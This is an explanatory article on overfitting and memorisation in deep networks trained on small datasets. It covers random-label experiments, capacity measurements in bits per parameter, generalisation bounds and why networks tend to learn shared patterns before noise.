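# Overfitting in deep networks trained on small datasets: memorisation, noise and the bias-variance trade-off

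## What does it mean for a network to overfit?

A model overfits when it learns features of its training sample that do not hold for new data, and predicts new data less well as a result. Statisticians knew the problem long before neural networks. A curve flexible enough to pass through every one of a dozen noisy measurements can be badly wrong between them. A deep network is far more flexible than such a curve and can usually fit every example in a small training set. It may still predict new data well, which the older statistical advice gave no reason to expect. Some of the resulting confusion is about facts, but a good part of it arises because researchers use "overfitting" to mean at least three different things.

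### Networks, training and held-out data

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. In a common design, the first layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights and sets every negative result to zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output with its own matrix, and so on until the last layer gives a score for each possible label. A deep network has several such layers. Their arrangement, called the architecture, stays fixed while the weights change. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) treats every setting of the weights as a different classifier, and learning as the search for a good one.

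The search needs a measure of how bad a setting of the weights is. People usually care about the error rate, the share of examples with a wrong answer, but it changes in jumps and doesn't show which way to move the weights. Training therefore minimises a smoother quantity, the loss. With two labels, a typical loss is close to zero when the score is far on the right side of the boundary, and grows roughly in proportion to the score's distance from the boundary when it is on the wrong side. A confident mistake therefore adds more to the loss than a less confident one, though each counts as one error.

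Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. Each step calculates the gradient ∇L(w), which lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. It then changes the weights from w to w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. One pass over the whole training set is called an epoch. Training on a small dataset may last hundreds of epochs, so each example contributes to hundreds of updates.

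Success on the training examples proves little, so developers keep other examples out of training. They use validation data to make choices such as the size of the network or the number of epochs. They use test data only once, at the end, because choices based on the test data can overfit to them. *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022) treats this as a separate type of overfitting with no standard method of detection. The generalisation gap is measured as the error on held-out data minus the error on the training data. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the true gap compares training error with the expected error over everything the data source could produce. A test set only estimates that expected error, and noise in the test set, its repeated use or a change in the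 data can distort the estimate unnoticed.

Some error is unavoidable. If 15% of patients with identical records die, the best prediction for such a patient is survival, which is wrong 15% of the time. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected error that any predictor could reach, and a model's excess risk is its expected error minus the Bayes risk. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) attributes excess risk partly to the architecture, if no setting of its weights matches the best predictor, and partly to the sample, because the weights that perform best on a finite training set are seldom the best on new data. Training that stops short of the minimum training loss can add more. Overfitting belongs to the part that comes from the sample.

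### The gap, the late rise and the fitted noise

Textbooks often define overfitting by the gap between training and test error, as do Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025). Others define it by the course of training, with training loss falling over the epochs while validation loss starts to rise. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) describes this as the typical view. Bandeira and colleagues define it as fitting the noise in a finite sample. Many authors switch between these meanings without noticing. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), for instance, introduces overfitting as the learning of noise and then restates it as held-out error rising while training error falls. An error gap, rising validation loss and fitted noise are different things, and each can occur without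 the other two.

A program can have a large gap between training and held-out accuracy without its held-out error ever rising and without picking up any chance pattern from the sample. For example, a program could store every training photograph with its label and answer "cat" to any other photograph. On an even mix of cats and dogs, it would score 100% in training and 50% on new photographs, and it would have scored the same 50% on new photographs before it stored anything.

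Real networks show something similar in milder form. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training. A convolutional network, whose layers detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, reached 100% accuracy on the training data and 85.75% on the test data with no measures against overfitting. Stopping training earlier would not have improved the test accuracy. A plain network with three hidden layers also fitted every training label but reached only 52.39% on the test data. Both networks fitted the same labels, including any wrong ones, so the difference between their gaps of 14 and 48 points reflects how well each architecture suits images.

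There is no agreed size at which the gap between training and held-out performance becomes overfitting. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* argues that overfitting is a matter of degree and that teachers wrongly present it as a yes-or-no condition. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the best deep networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only when it prevents lower error on new data.

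A late rise in the held-out curve can mislead in its own way, because much depends on which curve it is. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed linear predictors, which weigh and add up the inputs in a single layer, on training data that some such predictor can classify perfectly. Under gradient descent the direction of the weight vector settles down, while its length keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. Longer weights mean larger scores, and on an example that the settled direction puts on the wrong side, a larger score means more loss. One such example in the validation set is enough to make the validation loss climb without end. In a validation set of 10,000 that is an error gap of a hundredth of a percentage point, and no noise need be involved. (Measured in loss, the gap does of course widen.)

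The same thing happened in a deep network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise monitoring the error. Someone who stopped training at epoch 50 because the loss was lower would have ended up with a network that made about 40% more mistakes than the one at epoch 4,000.

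Error itself does sometimes rise. On ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network that Zhang and colleagues trained without any regularisation peaked at 63.16% test accuracy and ended at 59.80%. With weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, accuracy was higher but the fall was steeper, from 72.57% to 67.18%. (The peaks flatter slightly, since the experimenters found them by looking at the test data.)

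Validation error that levels off while training error keeps falling is harder to interpret. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) counts this pattern as a typical sign of overfitting. Yet Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved that for linear predictors on noise-free, separable data, it is about the best any method can guarantee. His bound on held-out error falls until the number of training steps roughly matches the number of examples, then stays level however long training runs.

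Finally, a network can fit noise without any sign of it in either curve. Suppose a random 1% of labels are wrong in both the training and held-out data, and a network fits all the training labels. If each wrong label changes the network's answers only for near-copies of that example, held-out error ends at about 1%, which is the Bayes risk. It may never have risen during training, and few people would call a one-point gap between training and held-out error large.

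A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. Sterkenburg and colleagues give a short argument that noise then sets a minimum for the gap between training error and expected error on new data. An interpolating network has zero training error, and its expected error on new data cannot be below the Bayes risk, so the gap is at least as large as the Bayes risk, however much training data there is. If the Bayes risk is 15%, even an interpolating network that predicted new data as well as possible would have a gap of 15 points and an excess risk of zero, because the gap would come entirely from noise and not from any damage to its predictions.

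Excess risk, the amount by which a network's risk exceeds the Bayes risk, measures the damage from overfitting, but the Bayes risk is not known for real datasets. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task whose labelling rule is known. The Bayes risk is 0.150 in one setting, and excess risk can be computed exactly over all 2^19 possible inputs. Training error had a correlation of only 0.14 with excess risk.

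A model is also said to overfit if a simpler one would have predicted better. *What is overfitting* (2021), the abstract of a philosophy talk, attributes some of the field's apparent puzzles to confusing this meaning with the gap between training and test error. The same confusion affects the term "benign overfitting", which refers to interpolation of noisy data that does little harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because overfitting already implies harm, and their term is clearer.

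### Wrong labels and chance patterns

The noise that a network fits comes from labelling mistakes and from inputs that do not settle the answer. *Machine Learning* (2018), a textbook, illustrates the first with a child who learns the word "tractor" from pictures, one of which shows an ocean wave. In the second case, as with the patients above, labels are noisy even though nobody made a mistake.

Sampling noise can occur even when every label is correct. When training data is limited, many of the complicated relationships a network learns come from this noise, so they exist in the training set but not in test data, even when both come from the same source (Srivastava, 2014).

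A network can easily overfit a small dataset because some irrelevant features will match the labels by chance. For example, a training set might have 20 correctly labelled examples, ten with each of two labels, and 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features set by fair coin flips. Each feature then has a one-half probability of agreeing with the label on any given example. Of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of agreement, 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196 have 16 or more matches, a probability of about 0.0059. About six of the 1,000 features will therefore match the labels at least 80% of the time. Another six or so will be wrong at least 80% of the time, and a network that can give them negative weights will find them just as useful for fitting the training set, but none of these twelve features will help it predict the labels of new examples.

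With 200 examples, a feature would need 160 matches to reach the same 80%. The probability of that is roughly 2 in 10^18, so there is no realistic chance of it happening even with a thousand features. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains more generally that fluctuations in small samples can look like genuine patterns, and that this becomes less likely as data accumulate.

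Weak coincidences persist in larger samples than striking ones do, however, and a network can add them up. Suppose every example has one more feature that always equals the label, so that the Bayes risk is zero. All features and labels are coded as +1 or −1, and a linear predictor takes a single gradient step from zero weights. Each weight is then proportional to the feature's average agreement with the labels in the sample. The genuine feature adds 1 to a new example's score in the direction of the correct label, while the thousand irrelevant features together add a random amount with a typical size of √(1000/n), where n is the number of training examples. For n = 20 that is about 7, so the predictor gets only about 56% of new examples right, although it almost certainly classifies all 20 training examples correctly. Its accuracy on new examples rises to about 67% with 200 training examples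 and about 92% with 2,000.

The two kinds of noise need different remedies. Correcting labels would not help this predictor, because they are already all correct. More examples would help it a lot, but they would not make the deaths of patients with identical records any more predictable. Statisticians classify the effect of sampling noise as variance, which is the amount by which predictions change from one training set to another.

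### How few examples make a dataset small?

No fixed number of examples makes a dataset small. In the calculation above, 20 examples were far too few to sort through 1,000 candidate features. With only ten candidates, the expected number of irrelevant features matching at least 80% of the labels would have been 0.06, and the same 20 examples would have been a fair basis for identifying the genuine one.

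Shamir's bound on held-out error also depends on how hard the classes are to separate. Up to logarithmic factors, it is proportional to 1/(γ²m), where m is the number of examples and γ is the margin, the distance from the best dividing plane to the nearest example when inputs have length at most 1. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 examples give a bound of about 1% when the margin is 0.1, but 100% when it is 0.01, which guarantees nothing.

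Whether a dataset is small also depends on what is built into the model or learned beforehand. A small training set leaves the weights underdetermined. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) notes that many different settings of the weights will fit such a set almost perfectly, and that each will predict differently on held-out data. The choice among them has to depend on something other than the labels. This may be the architecture, which made a difference of 33 points in test accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison, or knowledge that the developers build into the data. When Zhang and colleagues added altered copies of the ImageNet photographs, cropped or with changed colours, test accuracy without other regularisation rose from 59.80% to 72.95%. The copies added no new objects, so the network could learn from them only that cropping or recolouring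 a photograph does not change what it shows. By that measure, 1.28 million photographs were a small dataset for a network trained from scratch, while 20 examples may be plenty for one that has already learned from other data which 990 of its 1,000 features to ignore.

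## How can a network store labels that follow no rule?

Even a linear predictor can fit 20 labels using 1,000 irrelevant features, by combining features that happen to correlate with the labels. Deep networks can do the same on a far larger scale. Zhang and colleagues made this widely known when they gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs random labels and found that their networks still fitted the labels.

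### The random-label experiments

Zhang and colleagues altered the data but kept the architecture, the training method and its settings the same. Besides the original data, they used five altered versions:

- **Partly corrupted labels:** each label has a fixed probability of being swapped for a random one.
- **Random labels:** every label is random, but the photographs are unchanged.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one fixed rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images.
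- **Random pixels:** each image has its own rearrangement.
- **Gaussian:** the pixels are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the photographs.

The networks could fit all of them. The table gives the results of training on true and random labels without weight decay or altered copies of the photographs. The first row shows the convolutional network from the earlier comparison, a small version of a design called Inception.

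| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (also convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing useful about new photographs. Training on random labels took longer than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The loss was slow to start falling and then fell quickly. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels from 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network with settings not adjusted for the task reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

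Regularisation did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting them, but not Inception or the plain networks.

### Rademacher complexity and error bounds

A traditional way to guarantee low error on new data is to show that a model is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. If it fits the real labels all the same, they probably follow a rule that it has found. Rademacher complexity measures how limited a class of functions is, such as all the functions that one architecture can produce. For n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is

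R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, h is a function in the class, and E is the average over all the coin flips. If the best h gives answers of +1 or −1 and matches a share s of the coin flips, the sum comes to 2s − 1. A class that can do no better than guess therefore has a complexity of 0, while one that can always match every flip has a complexity of 1.

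Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, write out the resulting guarantee for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + R + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If a network has zero training error and R is 0.1, its error on new data is at most 11.8%, which is a useful guarantee. But if the architecture can fit any labels, R is 1 and the bound rises to 101.8%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

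Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes rather than two, but they expect the same behaviour in two-class versions of the task. Their objection also does not depend on the size of R. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs and the class of functions but not on the real labels, so it is the same for the Inception network with 85.75% test accuracy as for the one with 9.78%. No bound built from it and the training error can explain the difference between them. The VC dimension, an older measure of capacity, has the same problem, as does uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome of training. A bound could still be informative if it covered a narrower class, such as networks with small weights, but Zhang and colleagues found that existing bounds of this kind did not explain their results either.

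Becker and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement that works during ordinary training. They trained a vision transformer, an image version of the architecture behind language models, on ImageNet's true labels. They also gave each photograph a random label and trained an extra output layer to predict it from the network's last internal features, without letting this training change those features. By the end, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed when the rest of the network was untrained, so training on the true labels had produced features that identify individual photographs.

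When Becker and colleagues penalised features that made the random labels predictable, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Reducing a network's ability to fit random labels therefore does not reliably reduce its error, even though it improves the bound.

### A network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network is enough to fit any labels. For n different inputs, each a list of d numbers, they constructed a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that gives any chosen output on each input. It calculates

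c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0).

Here a is a list of d weights used to reduce each input x to a single number, a·x. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold bⱼ and an output weight wⱼ, and outputs zero unless a·x exceeds bⱼ.

The first step is to choose a so that no two inputs get the same number. Almost any random choice works. The inputs are then put in order of their numbers, with one threshold just below each. The first input passes only the first threshold, the second passes two, and so on. Each new input brings in exactly one output weight that had no effect on the earlier inputs, so the weights can be worked out one at a time.

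Suppose that three inputs have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, that the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and that the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The output weights must satisfy

0.5w₁ = 1

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1

The first equation gives w₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third becomes 5 − 9 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. If the third label were 0, only w₃ would change, from 10 to 8. The method never requires the labels to follow a pattern. The network's outputs between the training inputs are not sensible predictions. It gives 2 for an input of 1.5 and −2 for an input of 2.5, although every label is 0 or 1.

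A two-layer network with about 102,000 weights could store any set of labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as long as no two images are identical. This figure comes from the formula 2n + d, where n is the number of images and d is the number of input values per image. Zhang and colleagues cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 2,352. Their Inception network had sixteen times as many weights as the formula requires.

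Mathematicians have studied this question since the 1960s (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026, *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*). A deep network can store N labels from a fixed set of classes using a number of weights that grows roughly with √N, provided that the inputs are not too close together. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that this √N growth depends on the labels being discrete. If a label can be any number in an interval, W²L, which is roughly the number of weights in a network of width W and depth L, must grow in proportion to N.

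The deep constructions use fewer weights by encoding many labels in the digits of each weight. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits of information, so a network with only 1,000 weights would have to store an average of 1,000 bits in each. The theorems allow unlimited precision, but computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so a trained network will need many more weights.

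Some architectures cannot fit every labelling, however large the network is. Dirksen and colleagues point out that if a network ignores where an object is in an image, it cannot give different labels to two shifted copies of the same image.

### How gradient descent finds the fit

Even when some setting of the weights fits every label, gradient descent may not find it. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that it can for networks with one wide hidden layer and a squared-error loss. In their setting, the gradient is a sum with one term for each training example, and each term is proportional to that example's remaining error. Each example therefore keeps contributing to the weight updates until the network fits it, whether or not its label makes sense.

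An update for one example also changes the outputs on others. If uᵢ is the current output on example i and yᵢ is its label, then with very small steps

duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(yⱼ − uⱼ).

Hᵢⱼ measures how much a correction for example j moves the output on example i. It equals the similarity of the two inputs (their dot product) multiplied by the share of hidden units active on both.

For example, take two similar photographs with H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 0.5 and H₁₂ = 0.4, and let both outputs start at zero. If both labels are +1, the corrections reinforce each other and the errors shrink at a rate of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If the labels are +1 and −1, the corrections mostly cancel and the rate is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The network can still fit both labels, but it takes nine times as long. This is one reason why networks usually fit shared structure before arbitrary labels. It also agrees with Zhang and colleagues'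 finding that networks started to fit images of random pixels sooner than randomly labelled photographs. They suggested that this happens because random images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

The errors shrink to zero if no combination of them cancels completely. Du and colleagues showed that this holds in a wide enough network when no input is a multiple of another. Each example then has a direction in weight space along which a small step changes the output on that example but not on the others. This requires at least as many weights as examples. These directions let gradient descent fit one arbitrary label without undoing its fit to the rest.

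The proof requires a hidden layer whose width grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples that is 10¹⁸ units, and other factors make the required width even larger. Real networks fit their training labels with far fewer units, so the theorem shows how fitting can work but does not prove that real networks do it the same way.

Experiments on trained networks support the idea of separate directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving random labels to a subset of the photographs (10% in their standard setup). They then examined curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised example is associated with high curvature in a different direction, so these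 directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. Directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature. In the last layer, the tenth of directions with the highest average curvature responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled photographs as to memorised ones. Removing the flattest directions suppressed much of what the models had memorised and left most of their other abilities intact.

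*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that a small set of neurons, often spread over several layers, can determine whether a network remembers a particular example. In one experiment, the researchers reserved some neurons for individual examples during training. Switching these neurons off afterwards cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 examples from 99% to 3%, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. This shows that a network can store memorised labels separately from general patterns when it is trained to do so, though ordinary training may mix them more.

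### What memorising networks do with new images

With thresholds of 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9, the network in the three-input example could fit the same labels, but its output at 1.5 would be 6 instead of 2.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on each of three versions of CIFAR-10 (true labels, random labels and random pixels), varying only the random starting weights. The networks trained on true labels gave similar predictions on test images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but they increasingly disagreed on test images as each became more confident. Their predictions for a given test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

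This result rules out one simple explanation of memorisation, that every network copies the label of the closest training image under a shared measure of distance. If they did, they would also agree on new images. It also suggests that disagreement between networks could serve as a test for fitted noise.

Attri and Guth then varied the width of the network and the number of examples, from 3,125 to 50,000. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of examples. Doubling the dataset therefore required a network about 1.3 times as wide, with about 1.7 times as many weights, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. The required width grew faster for random pixels, although Zhang and colleagues had found that networks began fitting these sooner than random labels. The two studies used different architectures and training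 settings, and some of Attri and Guth's runs on random pixels were unstable.

Their most surprising finding was that a network needs to see each example fewer times when there are more examples to learn. The number should stay the same if the network stores every label separately, and rise if the examples compete for space. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n examples followed the formula a + b/n. For random labels, a was about 34.7 and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data. By this formula, a network needs to see each randomly labelled example about 59 times when there are 3,125 of them, but only about 36 times when there are 50,000.

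Attri and Guth interpret this as a sign that unrelated examples help each other, and leave the mechanism open. The formula also fits a simpler explanation, in which every network needs about 700 updates to get started, whatever it is learning, and then a fixed number of presentations per example. Each batch had 108 examples, so b/n epochs come to about 700 updates for a dataset of any size, and those updates take many more epochs when the dataset is small. There was only one run for each combination of settings, which is not enough data to decide between the two explanations.

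### How many bits can a weight hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage directly. They trained transformers on random sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. No rule can help predict random tokens, so any success at predicting the training sequences must come from memorisation.

The amount a model has stored about a sequence is the number of bits needed to specify the sequence without the model, minus the number needed with it. Suppose there are 2,048 possible tokens, all equally likely. Each token then takes 11 bits to specify, and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. If a model gives a sequence probability p, the sequence can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. A trained model that gives each correct token a probability of one half reduces the sequence to 64 bits, so it must have stored the other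 640. Researchers add up the stored bits over the training set and repeat the measurement with larger sets. The total rises at first and then levels off, and the highest total is the model's capacity.

Morris and colleagues found that language models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (any adjustable number in the model, such as a weight). Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. These are lower bounds, because models might store more with a better training method. The revised paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, appeared at a conference in 2026. It keeps the 3.6 estimate and covers models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

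Other measurements have produced different figures. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. For random sequences the model had not seen, they measured less than a quarter of a bit per sequence, as expected. They also measured LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. These held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and on which layers they modified. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits.

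Song and Ye (2026) report the lowest figure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, about 0.785 bits per parameter, measured in small transformers that had to learn one random label for each short input. They also found that the time needed to memorise a dataset depended almost entirely on f, the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. Their fitted formula for the number of epochs is 12.07e^(11.1f), so a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs and one that fills half takes about 3,100. This would explain why larger models memorise the same data faster, since the data fills a smaller share of their capacity.

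In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict the idea that a network stores a fixed number of bits per parameter. They taught one-layer transformers random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and searched for the smallest width that could store them all. With extensive tuning and up to 40,000 passes over the data, this width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A network with 4,617 parameters in its main layers memorised 49,920 facts.

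But that count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of trained numbers for every subject and object. The table grew with the dataset, and by 49,920 facts it contained 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all their datasets of 1,560 facts or more. This mostly resolves the contradiction with earlier work. Their results still show how much the training procedure matters. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed in the main layers grew faster than the number of facts.

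If the rates measured in transformers roughly hold for other networks, the random-label experiments stayed far below the networks' capacity. The 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, which is 0.1 bits per weight in the Inception network. A dataset of 1,000 examples with two equally likely labels contains 1,000 bits of label information. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, fewer than 1,300 weights could store them, so a deep network will almost always have enough capacity to memorise the wrong labels in a small dataset.

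## Does a network learn structure before noise, and does the structure survive?

In most experiments, a network with enough capacity to memorise every wrong label first learns the patterns that many examples share. Stopping training early enough therefore leaves a network that has learned the patterns but little of the noise. If training continues, the weights often retain these patterns alongside the memorised labels, even when the network's outputs no longer reflect them. On some small datasets of exact arithmetic, networks instead memorise the training set first and learn the rule only after up to a thousand times more training steps.

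### Why shared patterns come first

The equation from the last section, duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(yⱼ − uⱼ), can be solved exactly if the matrix H stays fixed. H is nearly fixed in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Researchers call this simplification the linearised model.

The solution splits the errors on the training set into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of H. Each pattern, or direction, shrinks at its own rate without affecting the others. If a direction has eigenvalue λ and the learning rate is η, the share of its error that remains after time t is

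exp(−ηλt).

The rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two similar photographs in the last section are eigenvalues of this kind.

If η = 1, then by t = 5 the network has fitted 1 − e⁻⁵ = 99.3% of the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1, but only 1 − e^(−0.05) = 4.9% of the error in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. By t = 500, no measurable error remains in the first direction, and the network has fitted 99.3% of the error in the second. Stopping at time t is therefore roughly the same as ignoring every direction with an eigenvalue below 1/(ηt). *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain copying in image generators.

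Large eigenvalues belong to directions in which similar examples have similar errors, because correcting one example then also reduces the errors on the others. A genuine rule usually gives similar examples the same label, so most of the signal lies in these directions. Independent labelling mistakes contribute equally to every direction on average, and most directions in a large dataset have small eigenvalues.

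Networks tend to fit smooth functions before jagged ones. A smooth function has similar values at neighbouring inputs, so the corrections for those inputs reinforce each other. Fitting a single wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours requires the output to change sharply over a short distance, and the corrections mostly cancel.

### The best time to stop

Early stopping follows from these rates. Suppose that the true labels contribute a squared amount s² along some direction and that label noise contributes σ² on average. With η = 1 and outputs that start at zero, the expected squared distance from the true labels along that direction is

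s²e^(−2λt) + σ²(1 − e^(−λt))².

The term with s² is signal that the network has not yet fitted, and it falls with time. The term with σ² is noise that the network has already fitted, and it rises. Their sum is lowest at

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + s²/σ²).

The best stopping time for a direction with no signal is zero, because fitting it can only add error. But all directions train together, so they must share a single stopping time.

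Suppose a training set of 1,000 examples has ten directions with eigenvalue 1, which hold all the signal, and 990 with eigenvalue 0.01. Let the noise be as large as the signal in total. Before training, the average squared distance from the true labels equals the noise variance. At t = 5 it has fallen to 1.2% of that, but by t = 500 it is back at 98.7%. Full training has left the outputs almost as far from the true labels as they were at the start. (These are the outputs on the training inputs. How much of the fitted noise reaches new inputs depends on how the network fills the space between examples.)

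Nobody knows s and σ for a real dataset, so developers use validation data to choose when to stop training. Early stopping works badly if the signal lies in directions with small eigenvalues, because the network then fits signal and noise at the same speed.

### Gradients that agree

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, reach the same conclusion from the gradients of individual examples. Each training step follows the average of these gradients. Gradients that agree across many examples add up, while averaging shrinks the effect on a weight when only one example contributes to its gradient.

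Their illustration is a linear predictor with six weights and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share a sixth feature that always equals the label (+1 or −1). The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared weight as on each individual weight. If all weights start at zero, the shared weight therefore ends at 0.8 and each individual weight at 0.2, which together fit every training label exactly. The predictor gives −0.8 on a held-out example with label −1 whose own feature never occurred in training. Without the shared feature, it would fit the training labels just as well but give 0 on the held-out example.

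If the first example's label is changed from +1 to −1, the shared feature at first pushes that example's output towards +1, the true label. Only later does the example's individual weight become negative enough to fit the wrong label. Training ends with that weight at −1.4, the other three individual weights at 0.6 and the shared weight at 0.4. The held-out prediction is now −0.4, which is half its previous size but still has the correct sign. The shared weight never shrank during training, so the predictor memorised the wrong label without unlearning the shared pattern.

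Chatterjee and Zielinski use the same idea to explain two common remedies, early stopping and weight decay. Once a network has fitted the easy examples, their gradients almost vanish and the few remaining examples dominate each step, which is a reason to stop early. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and only gradients that many examples share are strong enough to overcome it. They also propose replacing the average gradient with a median. In the correctly labelled example, each weight for a feature unique to one example gets a zero gradient from the other three, so the median is zero there and the predictor learns only the shared feature.

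### What experiments found about the order

The best-known early evidence came from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a plain network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and counted how often it misclassified each example. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When random numbers replaced the inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than expected by chance. This suggests that the network had found patterns in the real data that fit some examples better than others, while it had to fit the random inputs one by one.

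"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" (Arpit et al., 2017) measured how complicated the learned functions were by counting the held-out images for which a small change could alter the network's answer. Training on noise produced far more of these images than training on real data. When some training labels were wrong, held-out accuracy rose early and then declined as the network fitted the remaining examples. Dropout could slow the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy on real data.

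Arpit and colleagues found that a larger training set takes more epochs to fit, especially when it contains noise, but Attri and Guth later found that it takes fewer. The experiments used different architectures and kinds of noise, and Arpit's group counted epochs until training accuracy reached 100%, while Attri and Guth counted until 95%. The different thresholds could explain the conflict if the last few examples to be fitted are the ones that compete for the network's capacity.

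Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report that two-layer networks fitted wrong training labels slightly earlier than correct ones, an exception to the usual order. The networks were trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113, and every step used the whole training set. Liu and Lu argue that the two groups of examples pull the weights in partly opposite directions, and that each example in the smaller group has a larger influence. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear when each step uses a small batch, as in most training.

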